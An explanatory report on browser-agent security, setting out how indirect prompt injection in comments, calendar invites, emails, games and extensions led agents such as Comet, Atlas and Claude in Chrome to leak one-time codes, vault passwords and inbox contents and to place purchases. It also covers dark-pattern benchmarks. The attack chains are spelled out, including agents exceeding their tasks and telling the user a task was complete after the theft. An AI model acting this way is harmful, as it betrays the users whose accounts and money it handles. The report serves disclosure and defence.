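# The safety of browser agents on account, payment and credential pages

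## What a browser agent does and why some pages are riskier for it

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the steps, and ordinary software carries them out. People use browser agents to shop, book travel, fill in forms and use office systems that software can access only through a browser.

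Several companies sell browser agents in late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a Chrome extension available on every paid Claude plan. Google's own Chrome agent is called auto browse. Dsilva (2026), in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, announced in August that Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States could use it on their phones for jobs such as booking parking. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, released in July 2025 according to AI Agent Index's *Comet*. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge can also click and type for the user, though Microsoft has so far offered this to consumers only on its Premium subscription in the United States. Older articles refer to "Copilot Mode", which Microsoft retired as a separate mode on 13 May 2026, according to Jungco (2026) in *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge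 Gets Built-In AI Tools*.

OpenAI launched its browser, Atlas, on 21 October 2025 (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025) and set 9 August 2026 as the day it would stop working (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). The ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser, and a ChatGPT extension for Chrome replaced it. Atlas is still relevant to the research because studies from early 2026 tested it.

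### The loop

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train ticket to York on Friday that arrives before ten. The agent opens the rail company's site and takes in the visible text, the page markup (the HTML that describes the fields and buttons), a screenshot, or some mix of these, depending on the product. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists separate browser permissions for reading a page's text, for clicking, typing and taking screenshots, and for getting the screen size so that clicks land in the right place.

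The software sends this observation to the model with the user's request and a record of the earlier steps. The model replies with an action, such as typing "York" into the field labelled "To". The software executes the action in the browser, the page changes, and the agent observes again. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a planner, which breaks the task into steps, from an actor, which performs them. In simple agents, a single model does both jobs.

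After a few dozen rounds, the agent has moved past the timetable and fare choices to a page with the user's saved card and a "Pay" button. In the loop, clicking that button is the same operation as clicking "Search" on the first page. Only the model's training or software that the developer puts around it can make the agent stop before "Pay".

A browser agent can also act on text that a user watching the screen does not see. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested the agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026. All of them read text that was off screen, and the Atlas and Claude in Chrome agents also read elements hidden by the page's markup.

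### Account, payment and credential pages

Most of the pages the agent visits while arranging the trip to York are harmless. A wrong date in the timetable search takes a few seconds to fix. An error can do much more harm on sensitive pages, which come in three types: account, payment and credential pages.

An account page holds settings or private data behind a sign-in. Examples include the rail site's profile page, which has the user's home address and recovery email, and a social network's security page, where a user can switch off two-step sign-in. A payment page is one where money can move, such as a shop's checkout or a bank's transfer form. A credential page is one where a person enters, sees or resets a password, code or key, such as a sign-in form or the page where a developers' service displays a newly created access key.

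The types overlap. A checkout may ask for a password halfway through, and a bank's home page shows private data next to a button for sending money. The site's name is not enough to identify the type of page either, since the rail company serves its public timetable and its payment form from the same host.

An email inbox works as a credential page for the accounts registered to that address. When someone forgets a password, most sites email a reset link, and many also email a one-time code to confirm a sign-in from a new device. Anyone who can read the inbox, including a browser agent that has it open, can therefore request a reset on one site, open the link and choose a new password, then do the same on the next site. This doesn't work for an account that also requires a code from an app on the user's phone.

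Microsoft's support page lists both banking and email as higher-risk sites, where Copilot may ask the user to watch or take over. Yet vendors also advertise their agents for these uses. The AI Agent Index quotes Perplexity's promotion of Comet for "wrangling inboxes" and "staying on top of finances".

### Sessions and origins

A web server handles each request separately, so a site needs a way to recognise a user who has already signed in. When the user signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request to that site. This signed-in state is called a session. The site identifies the user by the cookie, so whoever controls the browser can act as the user until the session ends.

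An agent that works in the user's everyday browser starts with all the sessions the user has left open. Microsoft says that in Edge, Copilot is signed in to any site it is allowed to visit where the user is already signed in. To avoid this, Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies first or starting with a new browser profile. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, that browser keeps its own cookies, so it does not share the user's Chrome sessions. For work on sites where the user is already signed in, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* recommends the Chrome extension. Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* says that the Spark assistant can, with permission, use saved passwords as well as open accounts.

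With many sessions in one browser, something has to keep the sites apart. Browsers do this by origin, the combination of protocol, host and port. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

*o(w)* = (scheme(*w*), host(*w*), port(*w*)),

where "scheme" means the protocol. Under the same-origin policy, a script running on page *k* may read data belonging to page *s* only if *o(k)* = *o(s)*. The match must be exact. A page served over HTTPS has a different origin from the same page served over HTTP, and dropping the "www" from the host or changing the port from 80 to 8080 also makes a new origin.

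Roesner and Kohlbrenner illustrate the rule with a bank open in one tab and an attacker's site in another. The attacker's code cannot read or change the bank's page or access its cookies. This holds even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame, a window within a page that shows content from elsewhere. Browsers reinforce the rule with site isolation, which Lee, Keum and colleagues describe as displaying untrusted pages from different origins in separate processes.

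### How an agent carries data between sites

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but a user can still copy an account number from a bank's page and paste it anywhere. Wang and colleagues count such manual copying as authorised because the user knows about the transfer and performs it.

A browser agent is software, but it moves data between sites the way a person does. Suppose the York trip depends on a meeting in the user's online calendar. The agent reads the calendar in one tab, notes the time, switches to the rail site and types a date. This moves data from one origin to another, as the user wanted, without any script breaking a rule. But the agent's record of earlier steps, which Wang and colleagues call the interaction history, may also contain the hospital appointment listed under the meeting. The same-origin policy does not prevent the agent from typing that appointment into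 the rail site's comments box.

A browser agent can move data from one site to another without an attacker being involved. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to summarise the current page in a text box on that page. If the page embeds a frame from another site, the agent may summarise everything it sees and write the framed site's data into the outer page. They built a benchmark of 50 combinations of source and destination pages, most of them synthetic, and tested five browsers and six models on it. They found unauthorised transfers between origins throughout, with and without attacks.

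A user's exposure depends heavily on the product. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet all read frames from other origins, while the agents in Edge, Firefox and Brave read no frames at all. Copilot in Edge read tabs from different origins freely, but Brave, Gemini and Claude needed the user's permission. Roesner called the situation "a big step back for browser security". The tested versions are now eight months old, and reading a frame is only a precondition for theft. The researchers demonstrated the full transfer only on Atlas, and the embedded site must also allow other pages to frame it. An agent that could see only one origin would be safer but of little use for planning a trip. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, noted that Firefox was the least risky browser in the study and also the most limited.

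Comparing origins would not be enough to identify harmful transfers. *SPIDES* (2026) gives the example of an agent that copies a user's private recovery email into the public profile on the same social network. Both fields share one origin, so a check for cross-origin transfers would miss the exposure of the private address. The same check would flag the calendar lookup, even though the user asked for that transfer.

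### Indirect prompt injection

Besides making careless mistakes, a browser agent can follow instructions from the wrong party. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Kim and colleagues classify this as an attack by an outsider who cannot address the agent and can only alter material that it may later fetch. They consider web agents particularly susceptible because these agents process arbitrary content from across the web.

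A browser agent is vulnerable because the model receives the user's request and the text of the page in the same input, and it may treat an instruction written on the page as part of its task. On the rail site, a traveller's review could include an instruction to open the profile page before buying and change the contact address to one given in the review. A person would dismiss this, but a model may act on it. Anthropic gives an email example in which a user asks for draft replies and one message in the inbox contains a hidden instruction to forward the other messages to the attacker.

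An attacker can plant instructions for the agent on a site they don't own. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists third-party frames and user reviews alongside malicious sites as places where these instructions can appear, and calls this attack, indirect prompt injection, the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. Developers train their models to resist it and add filters, but OpenAI warned when it launched Atlas that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

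### Why errors cost more on these pages

An injected instruction or a plain misreading can occur on any page. Four properties of sensitive pages raise the price.

On the rail site, the agent acts with the user's full authority. The site receives the same cookie whether the user or the agent is clicking, and it has no weaker permission to give an agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension "read and change all your data on all websites". OpenAI's product then limits what the agent does with that access through its own prompts and site lists, but the sites don't impose these limits.

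An agent also copies secrets shown on the screen. A one-time code or new access key on a page goes into the observation and then to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that data sent to such a third party leaves the user's control entirely. Microsoft says Copilot's screenshots stay in the conversation history for up to 30 days unless the user deletes the conversation sooner. Masking a password with dots doesn't always hide it from an agent, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner found agents that could read what a user had typed behind the dots.

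Actions on these pages can also be hard to undo. A user can easily empty a shopping basket, but may be unable to recover a bank transfer to a stranger. An attacker who changes an account's password and recovery email locks the owner out of the usual ways to regain access. Replacing a leaked password can prevent further logins, but the thief still knows what they saw in the account. Google's testing prioritizes attacks that could do "lasting harm", and Parker gives financial transactions and leaked credentials as examples.

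Finally, the agent reads untrusted pages into the same context as all of this. By the time it reaches "Pay", its interaction history may hold the review, an advertisement and the calendar along with the saved card's details. An instruction that it read on the first page can take effect on the last. Kim and colleagues rate agents partly by how far they can trust their inputs, how sensitive the data they can reach is and what actions they can take. An agent browsing the open web from the user's own signed-in profile is at the risky end of all three scales. If the same agent read the review in a fresh profile with no signed-in sessions, it would have no account to change.

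## How hostile content turns an agent against the user's accounts

Many people want an agent because it can use their accounts. Even in a signed-in browser, an attacker who gets the agent to follow planted instructions still needs it to reach something of value and either send it out of the browser or alter it. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits software, describes such attacks as movements of data between four "trust zones", areas that should not exchange data freely. The zones are the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working record; the outside servers that run the model; the websites the user visits, each separate from the rest; and the wider internet, where the attacker is.

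### Four paths between trust zones

The firm sorts the unwanted movements into four classes. The examples in the table continue the trip to York.

| Class | Path of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the internet into the chat context | The agent reads a review that contains an attacker's instructions |
| Context in | From a site with the user's data into the chat context | The agent reads the home address on the profile page |
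| Reverse context in | From the chat context into a site or the browser's own records | The agent types a new recovery email into the profile page |
| Context out | From the chat context to the outside network | The agent opens a web address that has the home address inside it |

Any tool that loads a page can expose the agent to an injection, and any tool that makes a web request can leak data, since the requested address can itself contain the data. The agent often needs to read the user's data to do its job, as it can't summarise an inbox without reading it.

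The damage depends on which paths an attacker can combine. With injection alone, Trail of Bits got agents to repeat falsehoods, such as that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. With injection and context out, the testers got agents to send the contents of the chat to an outside server. When they added context in, the agent first fetched private data from sites where the user was signed in. This worked because the browsers attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests.

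An attacker can also get an agent to sign the user in to an account the attacker owns. In another test, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a sign-in link for such an account. The agent opened the link and silently signed the user in. Nothing had leaked at that point, but a user who didn't notice the switch might then enter private information into the attacker's account.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two old ones. In one, cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the browser includes the visitor's cookie. Many sites now defend against this by putting a secret token in their forms that pages from other sites cannot read. The token does not stop an agent, because the agent opens the site's own form and submits it.

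The other comparison is with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run inside someone else's site. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram account, and the user asked the agent to summarise the latest message. The agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them to the attacker. In some setups, it could have sent them through Instagram's own chat. The data would then never have left the site's origin, so rules that keep origins apart would not have stopped this version of the attack. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it tested, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure.

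### A one-time code in the user's inbox

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before release. Trail of Bits found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail, which it describes in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

Soon after the release, researchers at Brave, a browser company developing its own agent, found a way to take over an account. Chaikin and Sahib published the attack in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. The user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion. One comment contained the attacker's instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.

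Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It entered that address on Perplexity's sign-in page, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code. Because the user was signed in to Gmail, Comet could open the inbox and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read both and use them to sign in as the user.

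The attack chain uses every path in the table. The comment injected the instructions, the agent read the email address and the code into its context, it entered the address in a sign-in form, and its public reply gave both to the attacker.

After the user pressed the summary button, Comet carried out the attack without further input or approval from the user. Chaikin and Sahib question why a browser should have access to email when the task is to summarise a Reddit page. They recommend separating the user's words from the page's text before sending both to the model, but they don't consider this sufficient. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the browser should treat whatever the model proposes as potentially unsafe and check it against the user's request.

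Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A retest on 13 August suggested that a later patch had worked, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then added a note that further tests showed Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack. Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and knew of no compromised data, according to Particle News' *Brave Says Perplexity's Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*. Both companies were describing a version of Comet that is now more than a year old.

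### From a calendar invitation to the password vault

On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), which sells security software for AI agents, announced two more attacks on Comet that extended beyond a single account. Both began with a calendar invitation, and one, described in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, reached the files on the user's computer.

The researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The attacker's account sent the victim an invitation with normal meeting details at the top of its description and hostile instructions far below. The victim asked Comet to accept the meeting. Comet followed the instructions, which took it to a website the researchers ran and then to the folders on the victim's computer, which a browser can display much like a web page. It opened a file of dummy credentials and sent what it had read to the researchers' server by including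 it in a web address that it loaded.

In one run, Comet displayed a warning after it had sent the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it displayed none. A warning helps only if it blocks the request that carries the data. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* attributes the failure to control rather than detection, because the agent had no safe way to abort once it had committed to the task.

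Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, rated it critical and added a block to Comet's code that stopped the agent from accessing local files. Zenity calls such a block a hard boundary, one that applies whatever the model has read or concluded. A soft boundary relies on a judgement, such as a filter's estimate that a page looks malicious or the model's decision to refuse.

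Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February 2026 that its original attack no longer worked. But Zenity's research overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports that its researchers got past the file block twice, using address formats that the block did not cover. So a hard boundary can have gaps too, though engineers can at least find and close each one.

The second attack, also in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series, used the same kind of invitation to reach 1Password, a password manager that keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted vault. Perplexity had announced a partnership with 1Password in September 2025, and many Comet users were likely to install its extension. With the settings the researchers observed, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically.

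The user again asked only for help with a meeting. Comet opened the user's 1Password vault, revealed a stored password and sent it with the username to the researchers' server. A longer version of the attack gave the attacker access to the whole vault. Signing in to 1Password from a new device requires both the account password and a Secret Key. Comet changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen, then sent out the user's email address and Secret Key. Meanwhile, it told the user that the meeting task was complete.

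A second sign-in factor on the 1Password account would have kept the attacker from logging in with the new password. If the account had used single sign-on, where an employer's system handles the login, an administrator would have had to approve the reset. Neither would have protected the individual passwords, because the agent read them inside a vault the user had already unlocked.

1Password concluded in November 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product and attributed the root cause to the way Comet carries out tasks. It still added options in January to turn off automatic sign-in to its website and to require the user's approval before the extension fills in a password. In February, Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made Comet ask for confirmation more often and added a setting that keeps the agent off chosen sites.

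1Password has a point, since nobody broke its encryption or its sign-in, but its automatic sign-in gave the agent direct access to the vault. Zenity Labs considers the site block the strongest of the new measures because it would have prevented the entire attack if the user had added 1Password to the block list. When Zenity published, that list was empty by default and 1Password's long unlock period and automatic sign-in were still on, so users who didn't know about these settings remained exposed to most of the risk.

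### A theft presented as part of a game

Zenity's invitations disguised the theft as a step in accepting a meeting, while LayerX, which sells controls on how businesses use AI, disguised it as a move in a game. LayerX published its attack in June 2026 as "BioShocking", after the video game *BioShock*, in which the player's character believes in a false reality.

In one attack, the user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a hostile web page. The page rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After the agent learned this rule, the final step was to follow a link and copy the text it found. The link redirected to a repository on GitHub, a service that stores software code, where the user was signed in with a work account. The agent copied a username and password for SSH, which is used to log in to remote computers, and submitted them to the attacker as the winning answer.

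LayerX ran this on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension, and none of the six agents stopped. The experiment used a harmless plaintext file in a controlled setting, so it exposed no real credentials, but it showed that the agents would move text from a signed-in work account to an outside page without the user's approval. The redirect matters for anyone trying to keep an agent off certain pages, because the link appeared to belong to the game and only the address where the browser landed showed that it led to the user's work account.

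LayerX attributes the result to agents following the logic of a game instead of their safety rules once they accept that they are playing one. The experiment doesn't establish this, because LayerX doesn't report testing the same agents with the same request but without the puzzle, and some might have copied a plaintext file anyway. It also doesn't report how many attempts each agent needed. The setup requires more from the victim than Brave's did, because the user has to visit the attacker's page and have the agent work on it.

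LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* also relies on LayerX for these responses, so the vendors' own accounts are missing. LayerX submitted its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the affected versions are considerably older than the publication.

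LayerX proposes, among other remedies, that an agent ask the user before it reads data in a signed-in account. If the agent had asked to copy from a GitHub repository in the middle of a puzzle, the user would probably have been alerted. But asking helps only if the hostile page cannot answer for the user, and in one of the next demonstrations a page did.

### Messages and purchases in the user's name

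On 5 August 2026, Zenity presented its largest study at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The study covered Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports more than 20 security issues, though Zenity's overview groups the attacks by type and gives no total.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on Atlas. In the first, the user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post led Atlas to a site that the researchers controlled. The agent then opened WhatsApp's web version, where the user was signed in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. The attacker needed no password and took no money, but the messages came from the user's account, so recipients saw a sender they knew.

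Atlas had four protections in the way:

- a filter that judged whether a page looked malicious
- a filter for injected instructions
- a check on whether the user really meant to act on a sensitive site
- an instruction to the model to get the user's confirmation before sending a message

All four were soft boundaries, and the researchers adapted their content until it got past each one. Atlas classified WhatsApp as sensitive and kept its warning indicator red while the messages went out.

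The confirmation failed because it existed only as an instruction to the model. The model processed the attacker's text before it determined whether the user had already agreed, so hostile content could supply a false approval. A dialogue box that the browser itself displays, and that only a physical click can dismiss, does not have this weakness.

The second attack targeted the user's money. The user made a similar request, and another comment on X led Atlas to the researchers' site and then to Amazon. The agent put a tablet in the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers tried for a couple of days to make it click, without success, because OpenAI had written this limit into the code.

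Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, can place an order from the basket. The researchers had Atlas type a request to Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus did so. Rufus was working as designed, carrying out a request from a signed-in customer's session, so the researchers didn't need to inject anything into it. Its reply described the order as an Xbox, but according to Zenity Labs the order was for a tablet and Rufus misdescribed it. That may be why SC Media reported that the researchers had swapped the goods for an Xbox.

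OpenAI's limit worked as written, but it covered only a button. The site offered a second way to pay, so the order still went through and the user was not protected from an unwanted payment. As more shops add assistants that can act on an account, developers who block an agent at the checkout will also have to consider what it can type into a chat window. In this demonstration, Amazon had no means of telling a customer's message from one written by a hijacked agent. Neither Zenity Labs nor Gulf News reports a response from Amazon.

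Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" from prompt injection and said it was actively working on resistance to it. There was no specific patch, and Zenity Labs is sympathetic, since the product is meant to read content and act on it. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in the ChatGPT app. Zenity's study did not cover the app or the Chrome extension that replaced Atlas, so it does not show whether the protections work there.

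### From one inbox to several accounts

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that began when the user asked Claude to summarise the latest emails. One of them looked like a friendly invitation to coffee but contained hostile instructions. Claude gave the user the summary, but it also ended up running the researchers' code inside the user's signed-in session, and that code sent the contents of the inbox to the researchers' server.

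The researchers then used Claude to share every file in the user's Google Drive with an account they controlled. This gave them lasting access, whereas reading an inbox once exposes only what is there at the time. Changing the password or signing out of every device would not have ended that access, because the researchers' account was now an authorised user of each file.

They also took over the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. For each account, the attacker started a sign-in or password reset, and the service emailed a code or link. The attacker's script running in the user's browser found that email in Gmail and sent the code or link to the attacker. Taking over the Claude.ai account also gave access to the user's earlier chats, uploaded files and connections to other services.

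Claude in Chrome has a mode in which it asks before acting, but the attack worked in that mode too. The approval step covered the sites that Claude would visit, and running code on a page did not trigger it. For the Drive attack, the user had to approve a plan that listed Google Drive among the sites, so Zenity's term "zero-click" is slightly overstated here. But the plan was plausible, and the user could not tell from it that Claude would share the files with a stranger.

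Zenity sent Anthropic two reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's programme closed the first, dated 27 December 2025, as "informative", and HackerOne closed the second as a duplicate. Anthropic then told Zenity the second report was ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the Claude and Atlas findings as still unpatched when Zenity published them in August.

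Other attacks in the study used the browsing history to reach accounts. A website can plant false entries in the history after a single click by the user or the agent. When the agent later reads the history, it may accept those entries as facts about the user, and they remain until someone clears the history by hand. Zenity used this technique to make Gemini delete live servers in the victim's Amazon Web Services account and to make Atlas add the attacker to a private GitHub repository. Copilot in Edge leaked the user's browsing history. The harm could occur long after the hostile page was closed, so a user who checked the current page would find nothing suspicious.

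Agents could also reach programs on the user's computer that accept commands from anyone using that machine. Through such programs, Comet and Gemini gave the researchers control of the computer, and Copilot corrupted a database. Trail of Bits also warns that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker who hijacks the agent could steer it to a page that exploits one of the unpatched flaws.

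### Which product did best

Press accounts disagree about which browser did best in Zenity's study. SC Media thought only Chrome with Gemini did well, while Gulf News, drawing on Zenity's comments to *Wired*, reported that Atlas had the strongest protections. Zenity's own publications offer some support for the Gulf News account. *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the "most hardened" agentic browser the team had tested, but the overview ranks no product.

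The disagreement is partly about what to count. SC Media favors Chrome because the researchers had great difficulty getting Gemini to open a malicious address and could not get it to interfere with local files. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Zenity's overview, which describes an attack through Gemini that takes control of the user's machine. SC Media also reports that Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity had reported, and that Google paid the researchers a $1,000 bounty. The other companies said they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing.

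For someone choosing a product now, the record of repairs is more useful than the ranking, because Atlas no longer exists and all five products failed at least one serious test. The repairs show that vendors can block particular attacks, even though no patch stops models from confusing data with instructions. Google closed the routes that Zenity reported, and Perplexity's block on local files ended the attack that prompted it. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury has repeatedly said of the underlying weakness, as CTech quotes him, "This is not a bug we can patch away." But a vendor that dismisses a report for that reason leaves open a route it could have closed.

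### Commands from a malicious extension

Hostile content can come from browser extensions as well as web pages. Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, and several browser agents are themselves extensions. In an attack called ClaudeBleed, disclosed in May 2026, another Chrome extension could make Claude carry out its commands. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that the hostile extension had declared no permissions.

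A user who checked the extension's permissions before installing it would have seen nothing worrying, because the extension didn't need its own access to the user's email or files when Claude already had it. The demonstrations targeted data directly, so they didn't need to steal a password. An organisation that vets extensions by their declared permissions would also have to consider whether an extension can communicate with an agent in the same browser. Filtering web pages for injected instructions would not help here, since the commands came from an extension the user had installed.

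### Demonstrations and actual crime

Brave, Zenity, LayerX and Trail of Bits each got Comet or similar products to hand over private data, and Perplexity reproduced at least one of the attacks itself. This is fairly good evidence that such attacks are possible, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed. For the calendar attack, Zenity Labs repeatedly refined its text on its own test account until it worked reliably across many ordinary requests. Zenity points out that real attackers could rehearse in the same way, but adds that the process is noisy and gives vendors a chance to spot them. Measured success rates come from studies that run many attempts under fixed conditions and count the failures as well.

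Several of these researchers also have something to sell. Zenity says it opened Black Hat week by announcing a $125 million funding round, and its article about the local-file attack ends with a pitch for its products. LayerX has announced its acquisition by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Brave was building a competitor to Comet when it published. These interests are a reason to be wary of how the researchers describe their findings and which demonstrations they chose to publish. They don't make the findings false, and the vendors' acknowledgements support some of them. SecurityWeek and Gulf News describe Zenity's attacks without reporting any tests of their own.

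None of these publications identifies a person who lost money or an account to a hijacked browser agent outside a test. The closest confirmed crime that Zenity describes involved a different kind of agent. Attackers copied legitimate "skills", packages of instructions that people install to extend an AI agent, and waited while the copies built up a clean record. They then added instructions to search developers' computers for access keys and other secrets. The affected family of skills had more than a million installations in total before GitHub and Vercel, which ran the registry, removed the listings.

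The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety here than for most kinds of theft, because hijacked agents are harder to detect. An attacker who steals a password usually has to sign in from an unfamiliar device, and many sites check for that. A hijacked agent works in the user's own session, so the site's logs record its actions as the user's. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that corporate monitoring likewise has no unusual login to detect. A victim who found an unexplained order or a changed recovery address would also have little reason to suspect a comment the agent had read the week before.

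## Mistakes an agent makes when nobody is attacking it

An agent can spend the user's money or give away private details even when no attacker has put text on the page. On the York trip, it might misread the interface and leave a box for travel insurance ticked. It might read too much into the task and buy a ticket when the user only wanted to know which one was cheapest. If the bank declined the saved card, it might work around the refusal by paying with another card from the user's password manager.

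A safeguard against one of these errors may not prevent the others. An agent that reads every box correctly may still buy a ticket the user didn't want, and one that always asks before paying may show the user a total that already includes the insurance.

### Boxes, prices and buttons

Misreading is the easiest error to study, because researchers can show the same page to many agents and people. Several studies do this with deceptive designs, or dark patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) defines them as interfaces designed to trick or manipulate users into actions that benefit the design's owner, such as the site or an advertiser. The ticked insurance box is an example. It contains no instructions for an AI system, and it works on people too.

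In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 tasks on web pages with deceptive designs. They generated the websites for 600 tasks with language models and used archived copies of real sites for the other 100. In a typical task, the agent has to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page where premium shipping is already ticked. The agent could always finish the task without falling for the deceptive design. Each agent attempted every task ten times, with at most 15 steps per attempt. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent reached the user's goal and whether the deceptive design worked.

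The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simple research agent, along with two ready-made agents, Magnitude with Claude Sonnet 4 and Browser Use with OpenAI's o3. The deceptive designs worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts on the generated sites and 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The researchers also recruited 200 people, who were not warned about the deception and fell for it 31.0% of the time on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones.

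The agents could do the shopping itself. When the researchers removed the deceptive element from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. The researchers could not run the same check on the real sites.

The table shows how often each type of design worked on the generated sites.

| Type of design | Example | Six agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra is already in the basket | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
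| Urgency | A countdown timer | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | A claim that many people are viewing the item | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | An unnecessary demand to create an account | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

Even the best agent, o3, failed against obstruction in 85.7% of attempts. The category also covers pages that make prices hard to compare, so the figure does not measure how often agents fail to cancel subscriptions. Still, a user who asks an agent to end a free trial before it renews should check that the trial has ended.

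People do worse with sneaking than the overall averages suggest. They missed the extra item 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than o3 did. A user's glance at the basket before approving a purchase is therefore a weak check against this mistake.

These deceptive designs sometimes work more often on larger models and on models allowed to reason for longer. In the Qwen-2.5-VL family, Cuvin and colleagues found that the designs worked in 38.5% of attempts with the smallest model and 73.7% with the largest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2% as the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16,384. More reasoning made no difference with o3.

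Part of the rise may reflect competence, because an agent that fails before it reaches the checkout can't buy the extra there. The smallest Qwen model reached the user's goal in only 11.7% of attempts, so in at least about half of its attempts it neither finished the task nor fell for the trap.

But the models' written reasoning suggests that longer thinking can also do harm. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged visitors to get a particular one. With the short thinking limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different product. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later took it as a possible sign that the product was good and chose the advertised one.

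Models also made mistakes with prices and wording that they had read correctly. One compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90 and preferred the one with a crossed-out price of $1,669.99. Another identified a deceptive double negative in a question about sharing personal data, interpreted it correctly, and then picked the answer that allowed the sharing.

Describing deceptive designs in the agent's instructions, with examples, reduced the designs' effectiveness by 12% on average. Adding a second model that inspected each page and pointed out the deceptive element reduced it by 28.6%, but some agents still went along with a design after the model had pointed it out.

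Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) got less alarming results on live websites in *SusBench*. They used a browser extension to insert deceptive elements into the pages of 55 sites, including Amazon and Booking.com, and wrote 313 tasks that led through those pages. They tested Browser Use with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, as well as Anthropic's computer-use agent and an OpenAI agent that used the same model as Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. For comparison, 29 people each did between 10 and 20 of the tasks, and 25 of them thought the deceptive elements came from the sites.

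Agents and people both avoided fewer than half of the preselected options, trick wordings and hidden details. One page, for example, had already selected a plan costing $99.99 a year. Another mentioned an extra fee but showed the amount only after a click, and anyone who never clicked counted as having failed. Both groups avoided more than 85% of the fake social proof, forced actions, guilt-inducing refusal buttons and misleadingly prominent buttons.

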